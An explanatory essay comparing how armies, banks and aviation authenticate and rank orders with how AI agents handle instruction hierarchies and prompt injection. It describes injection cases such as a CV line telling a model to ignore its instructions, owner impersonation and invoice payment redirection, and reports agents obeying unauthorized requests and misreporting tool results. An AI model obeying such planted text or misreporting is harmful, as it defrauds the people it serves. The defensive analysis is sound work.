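# How institutions authenticate orders, and what AI agents can take from them

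## What it takes to know that an order is genuine

An order, or instruction, is a message meant to make its receiver do something or refrain from doing it. Armed forces, banks, hospitals and control rooms depend on orders that reach people by radio, telephone, paper or screen, often from senders they cannot see. Each has had to work out how a receiver can tell whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and their procedures include code books, signatures, call-backs and a second officer's consent. AI agents, programs that use a language model to read messages and act on them, now face the same problem. An agent with access to a company's mailbox and bank account will read text from many people, only a few of whom are entitled to give it orders.

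"Genuine" covers several properties, and an order can have some of them while lacking others.

### Authentic, authorized, current, lawful

Suppose a brigade receives a message in a general's name telling it to withdraw. The general has the right to order a withdrawal, but an enemy signaler wrote the message, so the order is not authentic. An authentic order comes from the sender it names, and nobody has altered it on the way. Now suppose the signature is real but belongs to a supply officer with no command over the brigade. This order is authentic, and a better method of checking signatures would find nothing wrong with it. The brigade should still stay where it is, because the officer lacks authority, meaning the entitlement to give this particular order within stated limits.

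Freshness is easier to overlook. The general ordered a withdrawal on Monday, and the brigade carried it out and came back. On Thursday the enemy plays a recording of Monday's transmission. The voice, wording and codes are the general's, but the order is no longer current. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of a standard textbook, notes that academic work on security protocols counts freshness as part of authenticity. Considering freshness separately is still useful, as Anderson's own example shows. Where the law voids checks after six months, a seven-month-old check is worthless even if nobody has tampered with it.

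A later chapter of the book, *Protocols*, describes cases with more serious consequences. Intelsat's communications satellites have mechanisms to avoid accepting a command twice, because an attacker who replayed one maneuver often enough could run a satellite out of fuel. An early prepayment electricity meter in South Africa compared each code only with the one before it, so a customer could buy two cheap tickets and keep reusing them by entering them alternately. A common remedy is a nonce, a "number used once" that the sender puts in each message so that the receiver can reject any number it has seen before. The receiver must therefore remember past numbers. Counters and timestamps need less memory, but the two sides have to keep their counts or clocks synchronized.

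An order can pass all of these tests and still be one that nobody should obey. If the general appears in person this morning and orders the brigade to shell a hospital, the order is authentic, current and from the right rank. But it is not legitimate, because a legitimate order must be lawful and properly made. Priority, or privilege level, is the rank that decides which of two conflicting orders the receiver follows. A high rank does not show that an order is authentic, since a forger will naturally pick a high-ranking name.

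A receiver's principals are the people or bodies whose instructions it should act on. Security engineers use the word more widely, and for Anderson it covers any entity that takes part in a security system, such as a phone, a communications channel, or Alice and Bob acting together. This wider usage distinguishes a person from a role, such as "the officer of the watch", which is a set of functions that different people take on in succession. Much authority attaches to roles, so a receiver who knows for certain that Jane Smith sent a message may still need to find out whether she holds the post today.

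People can also easily overestimate what a successful check proves. Air defense systems send a radio challenge to an approaching aircraft and expect a reply that only a holder of the right secret key could compute. *Protocols* explains that a correct reply within 20 milliseconds proves only that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles, because the signals can't travel faster than light. To conclude that a particular friendly aircraft is out there, the defenders must also assume that every copy of the key is in equipment that works properly, and that the reply names the aircraft and did not come from their own equipment. Similarly, any authenticator (a code, tag or signature that only the genuine sender could have produced) is evidence of who sent a message, given some assumptions about who holds the keys. It does not show whether the sender had the authority to give the order or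 whether the order was legitimate.

### What an agent is and what it reads

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The language model at the center of the system only takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input and carries out the actions its output calls for.

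*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness supplies a list of items from which OpenAI's server builds the prompt. Each item in the initial prompt has one of four role labels, which are, from highest to lowest priority, system, developer, user and assistant. The model's reply either ends the turn or requests a tool call, such as running a command. The harness runs any tool requested, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, and this can happen hundreds of times in one turn. Each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the old one, so the developer's rules, the user's requests and the tool results all accumulate in one text. When agents work together, messages from other agents also enter this text.

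A role label shows which slot the harness put text in, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text. Codex, for example, applies the "user" label to what the person has just typed, but also to standing instructions that it gathers from several sources and to a description of the working directory that the harness writes. Developers train models to give some labels more weight than others (an instruction hierarchy), but that training can only be as reliable as the labels.

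In prompt injection, someone exploits this arrangement by placing text in material an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. This is indirect injection, because the candidate never uses the system. In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the text in.

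The post's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which the contents of a web form ran as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent the older attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model has only a sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, from which it predicts the next one, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the same kind. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

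This confusion can arise without hidden text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who logs in properly and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee doesn't have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does. If the agent answers, it has obeyed an authentic request from someone without the authority to make it, like the brigade that moves on the supply officer's signature.

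Researchers disagree about how broadly the idea of hidden instructions applies. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. They argue that whether the department head did approve matters much more than whether that sentence counts as an instruction. A defense that stops the agent from using anything in the email will block true approvals along with false ones. This seems right, and it changes the problem from recognizing suspicious wording to checking a claim, which institutions have a good deal of practice in.

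### How an agent differs from a clerk

Clerks also get forged letters and bluffing callers, and are sometimes fooled. But a clerk who doubts a letter can telephone the sender or walk down the corridor to ask. An agent can use only the channels that its harness provides, and sometimes the only channel available is the one it doubts.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers probed agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own machines. One researcher wrote to two of the agents claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents rightly refused to go along, since the story was false. But they checked it by messaging the owner's chat account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and a thief using the account would also have said yes. The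 two agents then took each other's agreement as further support, although both were relying on the same account. Shapira and colleagues remark that a typical person with little security awareness behaves much the same way.

Memory is another difference. Bolin explains that Codex keeps each request to the model "stateless", meaning the model has no record of the conversation except what the harness sends again. Once the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Other agents store notes from one session to the next, which helps, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker who gets a false statement into those notes can influence the agent long after the original message is gone.

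Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how much earlier dealings with a sender help an agent refuse improper requests. In 300 scenarios, a user let a colleague give the agent a limited kind of instruction, and the colleague then asked for something outside the limit. With no earlier requests from the colleague, three models current at the time carried out the improper request in 30 to 36 percent of cases. After one to ten ordinary requests from the same colleague, the rate fell to 7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Familiarity with the sender's usual business evidently helps, but how much depends heavily on the model. An agent may also start each day without the months of familiarity that a clerk has.

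An agent also runs in many copies. People prove who they are by something they are, have or know, and these proofs all depend on a person having one body that persists from day to day. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with access can duplicate a model file or an access key indefinitely, and that no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. This makes it harder to tell which agent sent a message. A deception that works on one copy also has a good chance of working on the rest, whereas clerks in an office differ in what makes them suspicious.

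Finally, an attacker can easily try again. A caller who fails to fool a clerk has probably put the clerk on guard, but a fresh copy of an agent has no memory of the failed attempt. Shapira and colleagues report that several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian automated the process by having a model write emails to get an assistant to send a message its user had not authorized. Ordinary emails that claimed permission had worked less than 1 percent of the time. The attacking model, with up to three runs of fifteen attempts per scenario, succeeded in 96.7 percent. Persistence explains only part of that rise, since the model had the advantage of reading the assistant's rules beforehand and its first email already worked in 61.4 percent of cases. Still, a few dozen emails were enough to raise the success rate from 61 to 97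 percent, an improvement a fraudster could not expect from repeated attempts on a human office.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

### The payments agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's developer has instructed it that payments above $10,000 need the finance director's approval. A clerk asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. One of them, for $48,000, came attached to an email in which the supplier gives new bank details. A second AI agent, which handles purchasing, then writes that the director has approved the payment.

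Researchers have built and analyzed similar systems. In *GreyZone* (2026), a collection of test applications for attacks on agents, a banking assistant reads an invoice containing a note that tries to redirect the payment. In one run, the assistant selected the attacker's chosen payee and then asked the user to confirm, as its rules required, so the payment would be stopped only if the user noticed the name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer hypothetical case. A user asks an agent only to summarize invoices, text in an email requests a payment, and the agent passes the job to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was limited to reading. The payment service receives valid credentials and pays. It has correctly identified its caller but cannot detect that nobody with authority asked for the payment.

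A review of research on assistants that deal with several people, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), found no demonstrated method that reliably stops an invalid authorization from ending in a consequential action. For the payments agent, each message raises its own questions:

- The developer's rule raises priority first: does it outrank the clerk, who has asked for all the invoices to go out? "The finance director" is also a role, so someone has to settle who holds it today, whether a deputy counts, and what form an approval must take.
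- With the clerk's request, authenticity is the question of whether the clerk sent it or somebody else at the clerk's keyboard. On authority, may this clerk start payments at all, and does "pay the month's invoices" stretch to an account the company has never paid before? Freshness matters too, if the same request already went through last week.
- The supplier's email may not come from the supplier. The supplier is not one of the agent's principals, yet a supplier is normally entitled to say where it wants its money. Are the new bank details information that the agent needs for its task, or an order to change the company's records? They could also be real but out of date. And does the company owe the $48,000?
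- The purchasing agent's message raises authenticity twice, since that agent may not have sent it and the director may not have said it. If both did, is the purchasing agent entitled to pass approvals on? The director may have approved this invoice or last month's, and may have done so before the bank details changed. Legitimacy is open as well: a director who approves a payment to a relative's firm has given a real approval that the company's own rules may forbid.

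## Which instruction wins when two genuine ones conflict

Late in the evening of July 1, 2002, two aircraft were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems issue coordinated advisories, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend."

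The timings below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, when the crew had just begun to descend, their collision-avoidance system issued an advisory to climb. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed this out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the advisory, repeated the order, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own system's advisory to descend. The two planes collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

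Both orders were genuine. The controller was entitled to direct the Tupolev, and the collision-avoidance system was working as designed, so better authentication of either order would not have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed the system. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed the system. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, enough to pass under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

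The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Their airline's manual described air traffic control as the main condition of collision avoidance and listed the climb advisory as a "recommendation," but a different page prohibited any maneuver contrary to an advisory. The BFU also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an analysis on a pilot's website, that US regulations already put the collision-avoidance system first. Albright also describes a near miss in Japan a year and a half earlier, when a controller contradicted an advisory and two airliners with 677 people aboard passed within 35 feet of each other.

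Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to make pilots follow an advisory whatever a controller says before, during or after it, unless that would be too dangerous. This is now the rule. According to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as not flying into the ground (FlightGlobal, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). Crews learn the rule in advance. It applies only to one kind of order in one kind of emergency, and controllers still direct the aircraft the rest of the time.

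### An ordering and a rule for applying it

AI developers have adopted a similar solution. An instruction hierarchy consists of an ordering of sources and a rule that the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the rule formally for the order system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy source i. Working down from the top source,

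Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains at least one response, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each source of instructions narrows the options that higher sources have left open. The model ignores any instruction that would leave no options.

Unless the finance director has approved the $48,000 invoice, the payments agent cannot satisfy both the developer's $10,000 rule and the clerk's request to pay the month's invoices. Read literally, the formula then discards the clerk's whole request, including the small invoices that nobody objects to. A sensible agent would pay those and hold the large one. The formula allows this only if each invoice counts as a separate instruction, and it doesn't specify how to divide a message into instructions.

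Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy for language models in 2024. Their version had three levels: a system message from the model's provider, the user's message, and results from tools. If the system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. The idea is much older. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) compares it with Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model, a computer security scheme in which less trusted inputs may not alter more trusted ones.

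The ranking that OpenAI intends for its own models appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the models should behave. The version of October 27, 2025 has these levels, from highest to lowest:

- Root rules come only from the document itself and OpenAI's detailed policies, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.
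- System rules also come only from OpenAI, but they can vary, for example with the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from whoever builds an application on the model.
- User instructions come from the person using it.
- Guidelines are OpenAI's defaults on matters such as style, which a user can override even by implication. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has in effect lifted the guideline against swearing.
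- Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority at all, unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some.

OpenAI's "levels of authority" determine which instruction takes priority, assuming that each sender was entitled to give the instruction. OpenAI wrote both the root rules at the top and the guidelines below the user, so the levels don't simply rank people by seniority. To apply the ranking, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then drops any that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake.

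OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends having a chain of command. The alternative would be to train models to obey or refuse according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, which would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions for everyone. The company therefore sets few fixed rules and makes most of the rest defaults. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind revisions and can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

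### Teaching a model the ranking

A model has to learn the ranking through training. The natural method is reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to conversations containing conflicting instructions and is rewarded for following the right one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this goes wrong. A model may fail because the instruction was too complicated to carry out, rather than because it got the ranking wrong. The conflict can be so subtle that a second model acting as judge assigns the wrong reward. And a model may learn a shortcut, typically refusing anything that looks suspicious.

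Guo and colleagues built the IH-Challenge dataset to avoid these problems. Its top-ranked instructions are deliberately easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing only in valid JSON, a standard data format. A short Python script, rather than a judge, checks whether the response complies. To keep refusal from becoming a shortcut, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message includes a password and a note that it isn't confidential, and a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

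An attacking model without safety guardrails writes the lower-ranked messages during training. It receives the higher-ranked instruction, drafts a message meant to get the model in training to break it, and tries the draft on that model's current version. It then gets the script's pass or fail result for the response and revises the draft, until it stops or runs out of tries. The attacks get harder as the trained model improves.

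OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, in this way. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, Guo and colleagues report these changes:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
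| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat responses compared with those of o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

A model trained on toy conflicts over words like "kiwi" also got better at serious ones. When the system message contained a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. This is the strongest evidence that this kind of training teaches something general.

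The model's handling of conflicts between system and developer instructions did not improve, though, and the reason isn't clear. Perhaps it learned mainly to resist instructions from users and tool results, and learned less about how the system and developer levels relate to each other. These conflicts matter in practice because they are between OpenAI's rules and those of a company building on its model.

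The preference score, a measure of response style, fell by about an eighth. OpenAI lists this fall and the one in chat performance under the heading "No capability regressions." The heading is defensible for a measure of style, but the fall still leaves users worse off. Guarding against refusals also reduces robustness slightly. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, the model's robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

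The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded at 36.2 percent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained one. Having the trained model check each of its responses for violations cut the figure to 7.1 percent. When the researchers trained another model specifically to attack the finished one, its success rate climbed steadily. Hierarchy training makes attacks harder, but someone who keeps trying will still find some that work.

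Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* starts from two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each.

The two outputs serve as a right and a wrong response for the model to learn from, so the method in this 2026 paper needs no judge to write or grade them.

### More levels, more pairs

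Real organizations have more than four ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group chat whose administrators, moderators and ordinary members all share the label "user." But each added level has to be ranked correctly against all the others. With k levels there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so 4 levels give 6 pairs, 5 give 10 and 12 give 66.

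This growth matters if models learn the pairs separately, and the evidence suggests that they do, at least in part. A model that compared ranks the way people compare numbers could handle all 66 pairs with one rule, so the growth would hardly affect it.

Bolliger and Jäger trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on five levels of instruction, from highest to lowest: platform rules, the developer's prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool results. Given one response that followed the higher level and one that followed the lower, the model was trained to prefer the first by a margin. The margin was proportional to (j − i)(k − 1 − i), where k is the number of levels, i is the level that should win, counting from 0 at the top, and j is the level that should lose. The margin is therefore 16 times as large when a tool result conflicts with the platform's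 rules as when it conflicts with the user's message.

The trained model followed the higher level in 83.8 percent of conflicts, averaged over the ten pairs, compared with 81.4 percent for training without these margins. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, 5.7 percent instead of 12 percent. The untrained model scored 24.5 percent, but that comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the test used special markers that the untrained model had never seen, and about half the time it returned no text. On the same conflicts in plain text, the untrained model scored 66 percent and the trained model 79.3 percent.

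The model had the most trouble with conflicts between adjacent levels, getting 71.9 percent right, compared with 97.5 percent when the levels were four steps apart. Bolliger and Jäger also trained a version that treated the top three levels as one. It did well on many pairs but got only 51.1 percent right when the developer's prompt conflicted with the individual user's settings, a distinction it had not been trained to make. These results come from one small model with a single training run per version, and the tests involved no real actions.

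Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 12 levels of priority. They put a numbered tag around each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. Their 853 tasks include programming problems with a dozen style instructions, some of which conflict, such as indenting with two spaces or with four. None of the tasks was meant to trick the model. The best of the thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7 percent of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4 percent.

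These scores understate how often the models follow individual instructions, because a single broken instruction fails the whole task. The programming tasks have six winning instructions on average, and a model that followed each one 92 percent of the time, independently, would complete about 61 percent of them. That is close to GPT-5.4's score on those tasks with high reasoning effort. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

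Other results are harder to explain away. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of levels from 6 to 12 and added conflicts, while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points. In a version where the higher number wins, they also shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order. This would not affect software that sorted the instructions by rank, but it changed whether GPT-5.4 passed or failed on 16 percent of tasks.

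### Does a ranking make an agent safe?

The case for relying on a hierarchy can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Each piece of text the agent reads carries the label of its true source.
2. The ranking puts the right source on top for the matter at hand.
3. When two instructions conflict, the model notices and follows the higher one.

If all three hold, nobody can use a lower-ranked message to make the agent do what a higher-ranked source has ruled out. This does not protect against a bad order from the top.

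The training research mostly assumes that the labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues say that a trusted party must assign the ranks and warn that an attacker could give a malicious instruction a high rank. Even a correct label doesn't identify the person behind it. In the Model Spec, the user role covers input from end users and is also a catch-all for other data, and the model cannot know whether there is a user separate from the developer. If a thief uses the clerk's keyboard, the harness will correctly label the thief's messages "user."

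The right ranking depends on the subject of the instruction. Pilots put the collision-avoidance system above the controller only when the system issues an advisory. Similarly, in an office, the finance director has the final say on payments and the head of IT on passwords. A fixed order of roles can't express this. Suppose the finance director types into the payments agent's chat that no money is to go to new accounts before Friday, and a clerk then types that everything must go out today. Both messages carry the user label, and under the Model Spec a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. The clerk's message therefore lifts the director's freeze unless the developer has provided for this case.

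Numbered tags could help because the harness can give each instruction a different rank, such as placing the director's above the clerk's. The harness could even change the order by topic, but then it would have to work out what each message is about, which is the sort of judgment people wanted the model for.

A ranking of instructions also does little to settle questions of fact, such as where the supplier banks or whether the director approved the payment. The purchasing agent's report of an approval may arrive as a tool result, which has no authority by default even if the report is true. Someone can give such a message authority in advance through delegation, but the ranking doesn't settle who deserves that authority.

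Researchers have measured the premise about noticing conflicts more than the others. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations five times each through 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 of which contained a conflict. In some, the user asked for something the system message ruled out. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request. On average, the models upheld the system message 84.6 percent of the time, but the user's request only 69.6 percent of the time. They succeeded on more than 96 percent of the scenarios without a conflict, so general incompetence doesn't explain the failures.

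Scores varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 97.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in the tool results. Qwen 3 235B, an open model, resisted only 5.4 percent of them. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent on conflicts with users but 61.2 percent on conflicts with tool results, so doing well on the first kind does not guarantee doing well on the second. A company choosing a model for its payments agent should therefore test models on the kind of conflict it expects the agent to face.

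Resistance also varied with what the instruction asked for. Models resisted instructions in tool results 80.3 percent of the time when asked to disclose information, but only 49.8 percent of the time when asked to change the language or format of their responses. An added disclaimer may be harmless. Models resisted only 45.4 percent of the time when instructed to misreport the tool result's contents, which is more worrying because an agent that misreports an invoice can lead an honest clerk to approve the wrong payment.

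Developers can also put a warning about tool results in the system message. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, a detailed warning raised average resistance from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31 to 88.9 percent, but Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2 percent.

Some conflicts are hard to see because no message openly contradicts another. McCauley and colleagues included cases in which the system message banned the word "example" and the user asked for "a couple of examples." Models did slightly worse on such indirect requests than on direct ones, at 83.1 against 85.8 percent. Similarly, a clerk who requests five $9,600 payments to the same supplier obeys the wording of the $10,000 rule but defeats its purpose. Under the Model Spec, models should respect the intent of a higher instruction as well as its wording, but an agent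 that sees the five requests on different days may never connect them.

The premise about noticing conflicts is nearly true of the best models on scripted tests, but less true when attackers can keep revising their attacks. The premises about labels and about the choice of ranking depend on the harness and the people who set it up, so better training can't make them true.

A ranking therefore can't show that a message in a high slot came from the person entitled to use that slot. It can still limit what a message in a low slot achieves, whoever wrote it, which is valuable when the agent reads email from strangers. But if an attacker managed to place the sentence "the approval limit is now $100,000" among the developer's instructions, a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would obey it every time. The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, knew which order came from the controller and which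 came from the machine in their own cockpit.

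## Telling an instruction from the material it arrives in

Wilhelm Voigt had a long criminal record and had never served in the army. On October 16, 1906, wearing a Prussian captain's uniform, he stopped two small groups of soldiers in the north of Berlin and ordered them to follow him. He led the ten men to Köpenick, a small city on Berlin's southeastern outskirts, and occupied its city hall. He said the kaiser had ordered the arrest of the mayor and other officials, sent the mayor to Berlin by carriage, and disappeared with 3,557 marks from the cash box.

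*The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism* (Schneider, 2022) explains why the soldiers and police obeyed Voigt. A standard infantry manual required soldiers to obey every officer in the army, including those they had never met. A soldier who questioned an order risked arrest, or up to three years in prison if he did it in front of others. Under an order of 1855, the police were to accept an officer's uniform as sufficient proof of his rank. The uniform Voigt had bought therefore worked as a source mark, a sign that receivers use to identify who is speaking.

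The mayor, a trained lawyer, was more careful. He asked more than once to see the arrest orders, and Voigt replied that the troops were his authorization. The troops were real, and their obedience made the claim convincing, but it added no evidence because all they knew about Voigt was how he dressed and talked. The mayor also noticed that Voigt was breaking uniform regulations by wearing a cap. Voigt had not been able to find a helmet that fit. When asked in court why he hadn't objected, the mayor said he might have if he'd had six weeks to consider it.

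### Order forms and reserved channels

An army can make the marks that authenticate its orders harder to copy, and outsiders can hardly copy cryptographic marks at all. Institutions also have arrangements under which an outsider's words cannot count as an order, however official they sound.

The simplest way to separate instructions from other material is to use a fixed form. A bank's transfer form has a box for the payee's name, and if a customer writes "pay double" in it, the bank treats those words as a name. Database programmers get the same effect with prepared statements. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves gaps in it. Whatever a user types can only fill a gap, so it never becomes part of the command. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a software company's overview of injection defenses, recommends prepared statements as a model.

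Institutions can also reserve a separate channel for instructions. American long-distance telephone exchanges once sent their control signals as audible tones on the same line as the conversation, and callers who could reproduce the tones got free calls. The telephone companies ended this by moving the signals to separate circuits that callers couldn't reach.

Neither arrangement suits an agent very well. A form only works for foreseen requests, and people use agents largely for unforeseen ones. A language model also has only one channel, the sequence of tokens it reads. Researchers have therefore tried to build something like a form or a separate channel into the model itself.

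### How a model learns where text came from

A role label such as "user" or "tool" reaches the model as special tokens around a piece of text, in the same sequence as everything else. If an outsider's text can include those tokens, or something close enough to them, the label doesn't prove where the text came from, just as Voigt's uniform didn't prove he was an officer.

Sizhe Chen and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a design called StruQ. They reserved certain markers for the boundary between instructions and data, and had ordinary software delete those markers from incoming data. They also trained the model on examples in which the data contained a stray instruction and the correct response ignored it. SecAlign, a later design from some of the same researchers, instead trained the model on pairs of responses, one to the genuine instruction and one to the planted instruction, so that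 it learned to prefer the first.

Others changed how text enters the model. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Instructional Segment Embedding uses a second list for the token's category (system instructions, user instructions, data or output), and the model works with the sum of the two lists.

ASIDE, short for "architectural separation of instructions and data," instead applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The word "pay" in an email therefore has a different representation from "pay" in a user's request. The email's sender can't undo the rotation by changing the text, because the application decides which text counts as data.

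Red Hat describes the gain from segment embeddings as modest, at 15 to 18 percent over the baseline. It is more hopeful about ASIDE, whose rotation adds no parameters to the model. But developers still have to fine-tune a model to use the rotation, and in August 2026 Red Hat described built-in support from model vendors as only a possibility. These designs make the mark hard to forge, but a model may still give it too little weight.

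There is evidence that current models do. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) used models as judges, for example to grade answers to math problems. An automated attacker searched for text that would earn a passing grade without solving anything. The researchers put this text in the user's message in some runs and in a made-up tool result in others. Under OpenAI's published ranking, tool results have no authority.

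Across seven models and three tasks, the wrapped version did clearly worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly better in only one, although the researchers had expected the wrapping to help. On the math task, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 28 percent of the time when the text was in the user's message and 60 percent of the time when it was in a tool result. Warning the model not to trust the answer cut the rate to 2 percent without the wrapping, but with the wrapping the rate was 63 percent.

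An earlier test by the SecAlign researchers had suggested the opposite, with only 1 percent of attacks succeeding against wrapped text, but it used one model and a simple, unrefined attack. Model settings also affect the success rate. When Gros and Gleave replayed their attacks against GPT-5.4-mini and let it reason for longer, the rate on wrapped answers fell from 97 to 27 percent.

Gros and Gleave suspect that the cause lies in training, where tool results are usually right. A search result or a program's output is normally better evidence about the world than the user's guess, so a model may learn to trust tool results even while it learns not to follow instructions in them. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that someone had already verified the answer, which a reliable tool might also return.

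Another explanation comes from Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose 2026 study Gros and Gleave summarize. They measured how models internally represent who is speaking. When they put text written in a user's style inside tool labels, four near-frontier models represented it as 76 to 88 percent user-like and less than 20 percent tool-like. The style of the text affected the models more than the label did. Style also mattered a lot in Köpenick, where the chief municipal secretary, a former soldier, testified that Voigt's commands were "entirely military."

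### When the harness applies the wrong label

Even a model that gave every label its proper weight would depend on the harness to apply the labels correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that harnesses for coding agents sometimes label outside text with more authority than it should have. A harness assembles a new context when it passes a task to another agent, resumes a saved goal or runs a scheduled job. If it doesn't track where text first came from, text from a tool result can reappear as a user's request or even as system policy.

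All six harnesses tested had this flaw. Three of them also offer a safeguard in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, but the same flaw made that safeguard fail. In one case the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but still approved it, because the record appeared to show that the user had asked for it. The reviewer was in much the same position as the mayor of Köpenick, who saw real soldiers but couldn't tell who had given them their orders.

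This flaw is easier to fix than a model's behavior, since a harness is ordinary software and can store the original source with each piece of text. But even when the model has the source, it must still work out whether the text contains an instruction for it.

### One message can be both

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, argue that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on its context. In their example, someone outside a company sends an email asking when the company's next model will be released. The system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders. If the user asks the agent to summarize new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user asks the agent to respond to new emails, the question becomes a request that the agent has to act on or refuse, and it conflicts with the system message.

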